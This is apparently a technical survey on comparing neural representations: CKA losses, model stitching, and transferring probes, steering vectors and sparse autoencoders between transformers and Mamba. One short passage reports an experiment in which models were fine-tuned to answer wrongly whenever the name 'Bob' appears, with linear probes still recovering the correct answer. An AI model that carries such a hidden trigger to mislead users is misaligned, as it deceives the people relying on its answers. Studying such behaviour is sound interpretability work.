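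CKA can still serve as an extra loss term at equal width if something else keeps the student's coordinates aligned with the teacher's. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) uses it to train a 4-bit copy of a language model, and continually rescales the CKA term to match the size of the logit loss. Jung and colleagues also started their student from the teacher's weights. In both cases the student starts in the teacher's coordinates, and the CKA term does not push it away from them.

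A narrower student can't reproduce the teacher's coordinates, so the main argument against a similarity-based penalty doesn't apply. A learned projection takes the least computation and worked for moderate compression. CKA did better for heavy compression in Dasgupta and Cohn's tests, but it may neglect low-variance directions. Procrustes covers those directions better but takes more computation, which is the main reason Bhattarai and colleagues matched only the last layer of their OPT models.

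A student of a different design that starts from random weights does not inherit the teacher's coordinates, even at equal width, so the loss need not preserve them. The closest evidence comes from image classification, where Zhou and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on teachers of a different design. With a CKA loss on intermediate layers, the students reached accuracies of 75.98%, 75.67% and 68.97% on three teacher-student pairs, compared with 73.73%, 73.59% and 64.14% with the projection loss from FitNets. CKA also gave accuracies 1.4 to 3.3 points higher when teacher and student shared a design, so its advantage was not specific to a change of architecture.

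Comparing several measures after training helps to identify the kind of mismatch, whichever loss was used. At equal width, the error after the best linear map can't exceed the error after the best rotation, which can't exceed the plain error, because each measure allows fewer adjustments than the one before. In the example, the rotated student's total squared errors on these three measures are 0, 0 and 8, so it differs from the teacher only by a change of coordinates. The stretched student's are 0, 2 and 2, so the difference is a linear distortion that rotation can't reduce. If a converted model showed the rotated student's pattern, its hidden states would contain the same information as the teacher's, but in coordinates that the copied layers can't use.

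## Model stitching: running one network on another's hidden states

Model stitching feeds one network's hidden states into the later layers of another network and measures how well the combination performs. Distance measures, by contrast, compare two sets of hidden states without running any of the layers that use them. Good performance suggests that the hidden states contain what the later layers need, although a stitched network can also perform well for other reasons.

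### How a stitched network works

The network that supplies the hidden states is the sender, A, and the network that continues from them is the receiver, B. For an input x, the stitched network computes

$$F(x) = B_{>l'}\big(s(A_{\le l}(x))\big),$$

where $A_{\le l}$ is the sender's first l layers, $B_{>l'}$ is the part of the receiver after layer l′, and s is the stitching layer. Both networks stay frozen, so training changes only s. In a transformer, s is usually an affine map that acts on each token's hidden state separately, $s(h_t) = h_tP + b$. The matrix P can be rectangular, so the two networks may have different widths. Because s handles one token at a time, it can't move information between positions. In image networks, the same kind of map acts separately on each position in the image.

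Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the stitched network's loss minus the receiver's own loss. If the penalty is zero, the sender's early layers work as well for the receiver as its own, and if it is negative, they work better. The penalty is informative only if s is too weak to learn the task by itself. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers after the join, the results could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one, so they keep s linear and use an untrained sender as a control.

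There are two main ways to fit s. Task-loss matching trains it by gradient descent through the receiver's frozen layers:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x),\, y)\big].$$

The target y is either the correct answer or the output the receiver gives when it runs alone. Direct matching ignores the output and fits the receiver's own hidden states by least squares, which has an exact solution:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s(A_{\le l}(x)) - B_{\le l'}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

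Direct matching fits a linear map from the sender's hidden states to the receiver's. This is the learned projection used in distillation, except that both networks are already trained and frozen. It tests whether the receiver's hidden states are a linear function of the sender's. Task-loss matching is a weaker test of whether a linear map can turn the sender's hidden states into some input from which the receiver produces the right output, though that input may be very different from the receiver's normal hidden states.

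Suppose the receiver's hidden state has two uncorrelated coordinates. The first has variance 1 and determines the output. The second has variance 100, and the later layers ignore it. If the sender represents only the first coordinate, the stitched network works perfectly, even though direct matching leaves 99% of the variance unexplained. If the sender represents only the second, direct matching leaves just 1% unexplained, but the stitched network fails. After direct matching, the stitched network's performance is therefore worth measuring along with the remaining error.

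### Early results on image networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand categories. One sender was trained on the same images, another on photographs of places, and a third on a mixture of the two. They fitted s by minimizing the task loss and joined the networks at each of the five convolutional layers in turn. AlexNet alone had an error rate of 43%.

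| Join after layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The early layers were nearly interchangeable even when the networks had learned different tasks, and the later ones were more specialised. The networks had learned much the same information but stored it in incompatible coordinates. When Lenc and Vedaldi used the identity as the stitching layer, passing the hidden states on unchanged, the error rose above 99%, close to the 99.9% expected from random guessing.

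The same study found that the two ways of fitting a map can give different results. Lenc and Vedaldi trained maps to undo the effect of flipping an image upside down. From the third layer on, maps fitted to the hidden states had smaller reconstruction errors, but maps fitted to the task led to far fewer classification errors.

In 2021, two groups independently turned stitching into a general way to compare networks. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues joined pairs of convolutional networks that had the same design but different random initial weights. With task-loss matching, the stitched versions of ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, were almost as accurate as the receiver at most layers, and the worst join kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching worked well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several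 others. With no stitching layer, the average cross-entropy between the stitched network's output and the receiver's was 4.69, which is worse than the 2.30 that a uniform guess scores on a ten-class task.

The solution from direct matching was also the best starting point for task-loss training, which sometimes got stuck when s started from random weights. During this training, the stitched network's predictions improved while its hidden states moved further from the receiver's. Least squares had evidently removed some errors that did not affect the later layers' output and left others that did.

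Bansal and colleagues covered a wider range of training differences. Joining networks that differed only in their random seed caused at most 3% more errors at any layer, and joining a network trained with labels to one trained without them caused at most 5% more. When the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images replaced those of one trained on 10,000, the second network's accuracy improved. A symmetric measure such as CKA can show that two networks differ, but not which has the more useful hidden states.

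Stitching and CKA disagreed in other cases too. For one pair of networks, one trained with labels and the other without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately produced such a disagreement by stitching a network to itself, starting from the identity, and training s to lower CKA while keeping the outputs the same. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no change in accuracy. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) does connect the two measures, deriving an upper bound on the error after stitching from kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA. Because this is only an upper bound, networks can still stitch well despite a low CKA.

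### Why stitched accuracy can mislead

These early comparisons mostly joined layers at matching depths. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and stitched every block of each network into every block of every other. A layer's output worked well in almost any layer of another network at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to match only one or two layers at a similar depth. Hidden states from near the end of one network could even replace those from near the start of another. Untrained networks mostly stitched badly, so the stitching layer was not simply learning the task.

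Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that late layers keep more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or at least all the detail the task needs. The other was that the stitching layer might be "hacking" the receiver, producing unrealistic hidden states that happen to give the right answer. To test for hacking, they measured how far the stitched hidden states were from the receiver's own. Stitching layers trained on the task loss usually produced states further away than direct matching did, but the gap was smaller than they had expected, and they left the question open.

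Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence of hacking. For each receiver layer, they trained a separate network to tell that layer's usual hidden states from unusual ones. After task-loss matching, these detectors could usually tell stitched hidden states from normal ones almost perfectly, even though most of the stitched networks were very accurate. Some stitches produced unusual hidden states even when they joined a layer to itself and started from the identity, which was already a perfect match.

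A one-dimensional example shows how training can move a stitching layer away from a perfect match. Suppose the receiver's hidden state is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a state of size z with the correct sign gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At z = 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31. A stitching layer that multiplies every state by 10 reduces the loss to 0.00005, but the receiver never produces a state of size 10 on its own. If the target were the receiver's own output instead of the correct label, an identity stitching layer would minimise the loss.

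Even when a stitch stays within the normal range, the two networks may not represent the same information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to classify coloured patches and another to classify greyscale handwritten digits. They stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained s on the coloured patches, with each colour assigned a digit label (red as 0 and green as 1, for example). The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every join, although they contained no digits. The digit network scored 99% on its own task.

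Smith and colleagues even got high accuracy without a sender. They made one random vector for each class, added noise to create many examples, and fed these through a stitching layer into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two joins, 96.6% at the third, and 100% from the fourth on, compared with the ResNet-50's usual 76.1%. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially at later layers, although the stitching layer had to turn each digit's hidden states into those of a different digit.

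Their explanation is that a linear map needs only well-separated clusters, which it can assign to the receiver's classes in any order. When they added more noise to the clusters, accuracy fell. The same explanation would also account for the results of Hernandez and colleagues, since the late layers of a classifier separate the classes well. With ten classes, the stitching layer has to pass on at most 3.3 bits per image. A language model's stitching layer has to pass on much more, because predicting the next token means producing a probability for every token in a large vocabulary. However, the sender's last layers already hold a nearly complete prediction, which a stitching layer could translate in a similar way.

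Researchers also disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity still accept poor performance under task-loss matching as evidence that two networks differ. Smith and colleagues do not, because training may have missed a map that would have worked. Csiszárik and colleagues' results with random starting points support this caution, though starting from the direct-matching solution reduces the risk of missing such a map.

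### Direct matching and the backward test

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which is designed to reproduce the receiver's normal hidden states. When it gave high accuracy in their tests, the stitched states were also within the normal range. They checked how often each measure ranks the correct layer as most similar, using ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers. The correct layer is the layer itself within one network, or the layer at the same depth between two networks of the same design.

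| Measure | Same network: ResNet | Same network: transformer | Two networks: ResNet | Two networks: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by remaining error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

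For a given transformer layer, task-loss matching usually rated some other layer of the same network as more similar to it than the layer itself. Direct matching never did this, but when scored by accuracy it did little better than chance between two transformers. All the measures did poorly there, possibly in part because neighbouring transformer blocks really are similar. Balogh and Jelasity also compared each measure with differences in how well a linear classifier could predict an image's class from different layers. For transformers, direct matching scored by accuracy followed these differences more closely than CKA did on all three datasets.

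Direct matching does not solve the problem of the coloured patches. If colour and shape always go together in the data, hidden states that represent only colour can predict hidden states that represent only shape, and least squares will find the map. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this by also testing backwards, from the hidden states to the inputs that produce them. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it by gradient descent into an image x′ that the sender represents almost identically:

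$$\frac{\lVert A_{\le l}(x') - A_{\le l}(x)\rVert}{\lVert A_{\le l}(x)\rVert} \le \rho,$$

where ρ is a small tolerance. They fit s on these synthetic images, using the receiver's response to x′ as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the receiver also responds the same way to x and x′, the stitching layer learns the same map as before. If the sender represents only colour, x′ will have the right colour but no particular shape. A receiver that relies on shape then gives the stitching layer useless targets, and the stitched network fails on real images.

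The main test used a sender trained on images with a small coloured pattern that revealed the class, and a receiver trained on the ordinary images. The two appeared highly similar in their deep layers under standard stitching, whether s was fitted by task loss or directly, but their similarity quickly fell to chance under the backward test. In general, scores fell further the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's.

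To check whether the synthetic images were too poor to train any stitching layer, Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted s on them with the correct labels as targets. The results resembled those of standard stitching. They acknowledge that there is no independent standard against which to validate the method. Their experiments all use image classifiers. Text would need a different search for x′, because tokens can't change in small steps.

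Athanasiadis and colleagues also use an idea from distillation to compromise between the two ways of fitting s. Their loss uses the hints that Romero and colleagues introduced in FitNets to compare the stitched network with the receiver at the join and at every later layer except the output. An error at the join then matters more if later layers amplify it. On most networks, this loss gave higher similarity than direct matching and was about as resistant to misleading cues, but on a small vision transformer direct matching was more resistant.

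### Moving probes and steering vectors between language models

Stitching is useful in language models because a linear map between two models' hidden states should also transfer probes and steering vectors from one model to the other. Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as its language, corresponds to a direction in a model's hidden states. Such a property is called a feature, and a probe is a small classifier that detects one. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour.

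*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three pairs of transformers, with both models in a pair drawn from the same family and using the same tokeniser. Two affine maps were trained together, one from the smaller model to the larger and one back. The training loss combined direct matching in both directions with a penalty for maps that failed to undo each other. The table gives the next-token loss of each model alone and of the stitched models.

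| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched performance as close to the original and attribute the gap to the weaker model of each pair. That fits GPT-2, where feeding the small model's hidden states into the larger model gave almost exactly the small model's loss, but not the other two pairs, where the stitched models did worse than either model alone. For Gemma, loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, which raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from about 11 to 27. A linear map therefore preserves much of what these models share but loses information that matters for prediction.

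Individual tools transferred better. A probe trained on the 70M Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model's hidden states, once they were mapped into the smaller model's space, as a probe trained on the larger model directly. Steering vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular language worked almost as well after transfer for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they worked better for more common languages. Transferred vectors for following formatting instructions had weaker effects.

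The maps can also transfer a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few directions, many of which people can interpret. An SAE first computes how strongly each feature is active, $f = \sigma(hW_e + b_e)$, and then reconstructs the hidden state as $fW_d + b_d$. To apply it to the larger model, Chen and colleagues map that model's hidden states down, run the SAE, and map the result back up. With down-map $(P_\downarrow, b_\downarrow)$ and up-map $(P_\uparrow, b_\uparrow)$, this is the same as running a new SAE with the weights

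$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e,\quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e,\quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow,\quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow.$$

The transferred SAE reconstructed hidden states clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because its directions span a space with no more dimensions than the smaller model's hidden states. Still, on the Pythia pair, starting training from the transferred SAE reduced the computation needed to reach a high reconstruction quality by 30–50%, even counting the computation spent on the maps.

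Features tied to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well, while those tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, with few in between. Later layers may also use a transferred feature in additional ways. One GPT-2 feature that reduced the activity of certain attention heads kept that role in the larger model, but also increased the activity of another head there.

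*PRISM* (2026) applies a similar map to models that call software tools, moving steering directions from a smaller model to a larger one of the same family. It fits the map using only harmless inputs and the directions in which each model's hidden states vary most. Using only these directions reduces the number of parameters to fit, but could discard a direction that affects behaviour even though hidden states vary little along it on harmless inputs.

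### The identity as a stitching layer

None of these studies stitches a transformer to a recurrent language model, although the definition of stitching allows it. Both kinds of model have one hidden state per token between blocks, so the same stitching layer could connect them, and each half would keep its own kind of memory.

A converted model trained with a norm-based penalty should not need a stitching layer. If its hidden states after layer l matched the teacher's exactly at every token, the teacher's remaining layers could continue from them and produce the teacher's output. By contrast, when Lenc and Vedaldi connected separately trained networks with the identity instead of a stitching layer, the combined network lost almost all its accuracy.

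When the student's hidden states only approximately match the teacher's, an experimenter can still run the student's first l layers, pass the hidden states unchanged to the teacher's later layers, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. Unlike squared error, this shows how much the remaining mismatch matters for prediction. An error at one token can affect the output at many later ones, because the teacher's later attention layers compute keys and values from the student's hidden states. Joining the teacher's early layers to the student's later ones would test the student's later layers without the errors of its early layers.

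If stitching with the identity map fails, a fitted stitching layer can help show why. If direct matching succeeds, that suggests the student has the right information in different coordinates. If only task-loss matching succeeds, the student's hidden states are good enough to predict the text, but a linear map can't bring them close enough to the teacher's for the later layers to use. This result is harder to interpret because the stitching layer might also have found inputs that lower the receiver's loss without resembling the teacher's hidden states.

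An identity stitch has no parameters to train, so it can't push hidden states out of range or assign clusters to new classes. But training the student on the teacher's hidden states is a form of direct matching, with a whole network in place of the linear map. If two properties of the text almost always occur together, the student could learn to produce the teacher's hidden states from the wrong one, as with colour and shape. A successful identity stitch therefore shows that the teacher's later layers can use the student's hidden states on the kind of text tested. Testing whether both networks respond to the same properties requires text in which one property occurs without the other.

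An exact match would also remove the need to translate interpretability tools. When both maps are the identity, the formulas for transferring an SAE return the original weights. The teacher's probes and SAEs should then give the same readings on the student's hidden states as on the teacher's. Steering is less certain to transfer, because its effect depends on how the student's own later layers respond to the changed hidden states.

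## Features that transformers and recurrent models share without being aligned

A transformer and a recurrent model trained separately on similar text share many features, so a student's features may resemble its teacher's for reasons unrelated to alignment. Only resemblance beyond that found between separately trained models counts as an effect of alignment.

### Do the same tools work?

Researchers compared how interpretability methods work on the two kinds of model before they compared features. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three methods developed for transformers to Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, and RWKV, another recurrent language model. Steering vectors changed the probability of a chosen behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. With a "tuned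 lens", which fits an affine map to read a next-token prediction from each layer's hidden states, predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

For the third test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained on prompts without Bob could still recover the correct answer from the hidden states in both Mamba and the transformer.

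Each tool was fitted separately to each model, so the results show that recurrent models also hold useful information in a linear form, but not that they use the same features as transformers. Later studies have compared individual features and circuits (groups of components that carry out a particular computation).

### Matching features and checking the match

Researchers can use SAEs to compare two models feature by feature. They train one SAE on each model's hidden states, run both models on the same text, and record how strongly each feature activates on every token. For each feature in one model, they then find the feature in the other whose activations are most similar. The models should share a tokeniser so that their tokens line up.

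One measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation between activation strengths. If $a_i$ is the activation of feature i in the first model and $b_j$ that of feature j in the second, the best-match score is

$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i-\mu_i)(b_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where μ and σ are each feature's mean and standard deviation over all tokens. The other common measure, Jaccard similarity, ignores strength. If $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the sets of tokens on which the two features are active, it is

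$$J(i,j) = \frac{|A_i \cap B_j|}{|A_i \cup B_j|}.$$

Jaccard similarity and correlation can differ widely for the same pair of features. If two features are active on the same two tokens out of ten, one with strengths 1 and 5 and the other with 5 and 1, their Jaccard similarity is 1 but their correlation is 0.29. If one feature is active on a single token out of a hundred with strength 10, and another is active on that token with the same strength but also on nine others with strength 0.1, their correlation is above 0.99 but their Jaccard similarity is 0.1.

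Correlation and Jaccard similarity also differ in the values expected by chance. Two features that fire independently have an expected correlation of zero, however often they fire. If they fire on fractions $p$ and $q$ of the tokens, their Jaccard similarity is about $pq/(p+q-pq)$, which is 0.005 when each fires on 1% of tokens and 0.33 when each fires on half of them.

Picking the best match from many thousands of candidates raises the score even when nothing matches. A random-pairing control measures this effect. It can shift the second model's activations by several thousand tokens, so that they come from different passages than the first model's, and then repeat the search. Another control compares two models of the same architecture trained from different random seeds, since even these do not learn identical features. A third compares two SAEs trained on the same model, because SAE training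 is partly random.

Changing only the random seed can greatly change which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds and found that only 30% of the features were shared. But a feature without a counterpart in another SAE doesn't necessarily mean that information is missing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that change from seed to seed tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces each time, so two SAEs may represent the same subspace using different directions. It also found that the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

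A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary of features for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of pairs of transformers, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but included no recurrent models.

### Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) is the best-controlled comparison of a transformer with a recurrent model. It compares Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which have the same tokeniser, training dataset and hidden-state size (768). Mamba has 24 blocks to Pythia's 12, because a Mamba block combines the sequence mixer and the feed-forward part. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every block of both models, then searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature most correlated with each Pythia feature over a million tokens.

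| Pythia features compared with | Average best-match correlation |
|---|---|
| A second SAE on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing only the SAE seed lowers the average correlation between best-matching features from 1 to 0.81. Changing the model seed as well lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Over 30% of Pythia's features have a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. For more than 60%, the best match in Mamba is about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model. Results for RWKV are similar, though slightly lower.

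The gap of 0.02 probably understates the effect of architecture. The search in Mamba covered 24 SAEs, or about 590,000 features, while the search in the second Pythia model covered 12 SAEs and half as many features. A larger pool gives each feature more chances of a good match. Limiting the Mamba search to 12 layers would have made the comparison fairer.

Wang and colleagues did not include a random-pairing control either. They ran the same search on individual neurons and found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba, which suggests that searching a large pool does not by itself produce high correlations. But neurons and SAE features fire in such different patterns that this result can't replace a control using the features themselves.

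The average also depends on what kinds of feature an SAE finds. The features with the highest correlations were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. Both models receive the token as input, so such a feature is little evidence of what either has learned. Training an SAE on an untrained Mamba would show how many of these matches come from the input alone. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the features for complexity and found that more complex ones had lower correlations, both between architectures and between the two Pythia models. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

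Matching features appeared at similar relative depths. A feature from Pythia's layer l usually had its best match near Mamba's layer 2l. In the reverse search, Mamba's first five layers mostly matched Pythia's first two, which suggests that Mamba uses a somewhat larger share of its layers for simple features.

### Induction, one token late

Two models can have similar features but compute them differently. Wang and colleagues therefore also traced a circuit for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A model with this ability predicts "Curie" after reading "Marie Curie" and later "Marie".

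When "Marie" appears again after an earlier "Marie Curie", a transformer usually uses two attention heads in different layers to predict "Curie". At the earlier "Curie", the first head copies information about the previous token, so the hidden state there records that "Marie" came before. At the second "Marie", the other head uses that record to attend to "Curie" and copies it into the prediction.

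Mamba has no attention heads. Each block contains a short convolution, which mixes a token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, followed by a recurrent memory. To find which parts mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal value at a time with its value from a text where the key word was different, and measured how much the correct answer's score fell. They used random token sequences in place of real names.

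Replacing layer 17's memory just before the second "Marie" lowered the correct token's logit by 8 to 10. Replacing layer 20's memory had a much smaller effect, and most other layers had almost none. In layer 17, the crucial information entered the memory at "won", the token after "Marie Curie". The convolution had combined the two names at that token, and the combination was stored to be retrieved later.

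Wang and colleagues call this delay the "off-by-one" motif. The convolution's window already includes both words at "Curie", so Mamba could have stored the pair one token earlier. They found the same delay in a task where the model must identify which of two people received a gift, and could not explain it.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found independent evidence for the delay. They trained small models from scratch to read a list of key-value pairs and then give the value for one of the keys. After corrupting that key in the list, they restored the original internal vector at one position at a time to see which position recovered the answer. In transformers it was the value's position, as the two-head circuit predicts. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the convolution carried the information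 to the next key, one token after the value.

The convolution was essential to this solution. Mamba models without one, or with one that covered only the current token, failed to learn the task. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports similarly separate roles for the convolution and the recurrent memory in small Mamba-2 models. On a task that required information from 16 tokens back, the models improved only when the convolution was long enough to reach that far. Once it was, further improvement came mainly from a larger recurrent memory.

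But the architecture doesn't fully determine the circuit. In a second task by Arora and colleagues, a variable number of tokens separated the key from its value. When Mamba learned this task without a convolution, it used two layers and stored the key's information at the value, as a transformer does.

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) reports a retrieval mechanism shared by larger models trained on ordinary text. In both Llama-3.1-8B and the separately trained Falcon-Mamba-7B, "gather" heads condense a segment of text into its last token, and "aggregate" heads combine these summaries to find the answer. (In Mamba, a "head" is a part of the recurrent mixer treated as a mixing matrix.) Only a few heads do this. In a pruned Llama, disabling a single one reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 66% to 25%, which is no better than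 guessing. The recurrent models' mixing matrices were smoother, which made it harder for them to pick out exact tokens. A third model, Llamba-8B, also showed the mechanism, but it was distilled from Llama, so it can't serve as an unaligned baseline.

Bick, Xing and Gu contrast their result with that of Arora and colleagues, who had found different mechanisms in transformers and most SSMs. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of shallow models and synthetic tasks. The results on Mamba's convolution narrow the disagreement, because both studies now describe retrieval in two stages, carried out by different components in each architecture.

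Hidden-state alignment compares two models at the same token, so it matters where each model stores information. In a transformer, the hidden state at "Curie" between two layers includes the fact that "Marie" came before it. In Mamba's one-layer version, that fact goes from the convolution straight into the recurrent memory and need not appear in any hidden state between blocks. Two models can therefore use similar algorithms but have different hidden states at the tokens involved.

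### Two conflicting results from 2026

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about how much Mamba-130M's features match those of transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with features of Pythia-70M. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of features can be transferred between Mamba and a transformer. The table compares their methods with those of Wang and colleagues, who used Pythia-160M as the transformer.

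| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | Correlation of strengths | Jaccard similarity | Not defined |
| Layers compared | All | One middle layer per model | Not stated |
| SAE features per layer, Mamba | 24,576 | 12,288 | 230 |
| SAE features per layer, transformer | 24,576 | 32,768 | Not stated |
| Result | Average best match 0.74 | Best matches from 0.23 to 0.41 | Activation similarity 0.78, functional similarity 0.23, 5% transferable |
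| Control | Second model seed, second SAE seed | None | None reported |

The figure of 99.98% depends almost entirely on the threshold Nagaraj and colleagues chose. They recorded each Mamba feature's best Jaccard similarity with any Pythia feature over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. The scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.412, and after seeing this range they defined "aligned" as anything above 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, no feature would have counted as aligned. If two features each fire on 100 tokens, they share about 52 of those tokens at a score of 0.35, and only about 58 at the highest score in the study.

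The narrow range of scores is also odd. Features that detect a single punctuation mark should match almost perfectly, as they did for Wang and colleagues. Some features may fire very often, since any activation above zero counted as firing, and this could explain the range. If a Pythia feature fired on every token, its Jaccard similarity with any Mamba feature would equal the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature fired. Mamba features that fired on 23% to 41% of tokens would then produce exactly this range of scores without any shared meaning. Nagaraj and colleagues do not report firing rates, so this explanation remains possible. They acknowledge that the categories only describe the observed scores and that a comparison with random pairs is still needed.

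Nagaraj and colleagues also examined the three features below the threshold. One responded to slashes in web addresses, a hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign words, whereas its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size memory forces it to combine unrelated details in one feature. But the SAE's input is the hidden state between blocks, not the recurrent memory, and Mamba's hidden state is wider than Pythia-70M's (768 numbers against 512). The Mamba SAE's smaller size is a simpler explanation, which they concede they can't exclude.

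The figures from Mohan and colleagues are harder to assess. Their work is mainly about improving Mamba by amplifying certain activations, and the comparison with a transformer takes up a few sentences of an appendix. They give an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23, but no formula for either, and do not explain what makes a feature transferable. (A separate "universality" score of 78% measures how consistently Mamba's own circuits respond to different kinds of text.)

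Some choices in the study would make a low transfer rate likely regardless of architecture. The SAE compresses a 768-dimensional hidden state into 230 features, whereas an SAE normally has many more features than the hidden state has dimensions. Each feature therefore probably combines several properties, which makes an exact counterpart in another model less likely. Much of the other analysis uses 768 "subspaces", apparently the individual coordinates of Mamba's hidden state, and separately trained networks do not share coordinates. GPT-2 Small also has a different tokeniser and different training data from Mamba, so architecture is not the only difference between them.

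The choice of measure therefore explains much of the apparent conflict. An activation similarity of 0.78 is compatible with Wang and colleagues' average of 0.74, although the two may not measure the same thing. The remaining disagreement is about function. Correlation and Jaccard similarity compare only when features fire, and two features can fire on the same tokens while later layers use them differently. Chen and colleagues found a mild case of this when they transferred a GPT-2 feature to a larger model, where it took on an additional role.

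To test directly whether matched features have the same effect, one could remove each from its own model and compare how the two models' next-token probabilities change. Running the same test on two Pythia models trained from different seeds would show how much of any difference was due to architecture. Without such a test, there is fairly strong evidence that the shared features respond to the same inputs, but weak evidence that they affect the output in the same way.

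## How much of an attention layer a fixed-size memory can reproduce

Training can bring a student's hidden states only as close to the teacher's as the student's mixer allows. A recurrent head, unlike an attention head, has to store everything it will use later in one matrix of fixed size. How much information this loses depends on the attention pattern. Some patterns span the whole text but can be reproduced with almost no memory, while others require storing every token.

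### Hankel rank

Suppose a text is cut after token k. Everything that the first k tokens contribute to later outputs lies in one block of the mixing matrix, with rows k+1 to T and columns 1 to k:

$$H_k = M_{k+1:T,\;1:k}.$$

The rank of this block is the number of linearly independent rows it has. It counts how many separate summaries of the past the later outputs draw on. The Hankel rank is the largest of these ranks over all cuts:

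$$n_{\min} = \max_{1\le k<T}\ \operatorname{rank}(H_k).$$

A recurrent head with state size n can't produce a mixing matrix whose Hankel rank is above n. Every entry of $H_k$ splits at the cut into two factors:

$$M_{ij} = \underbrace{(B_j A_{j+1}\cdots A_k)}_{1\times n}\;\underbrace{(A_{k+1}\cdots A_i\, q_i)}_{n\times 1}, \qquad j\le k<i.$$

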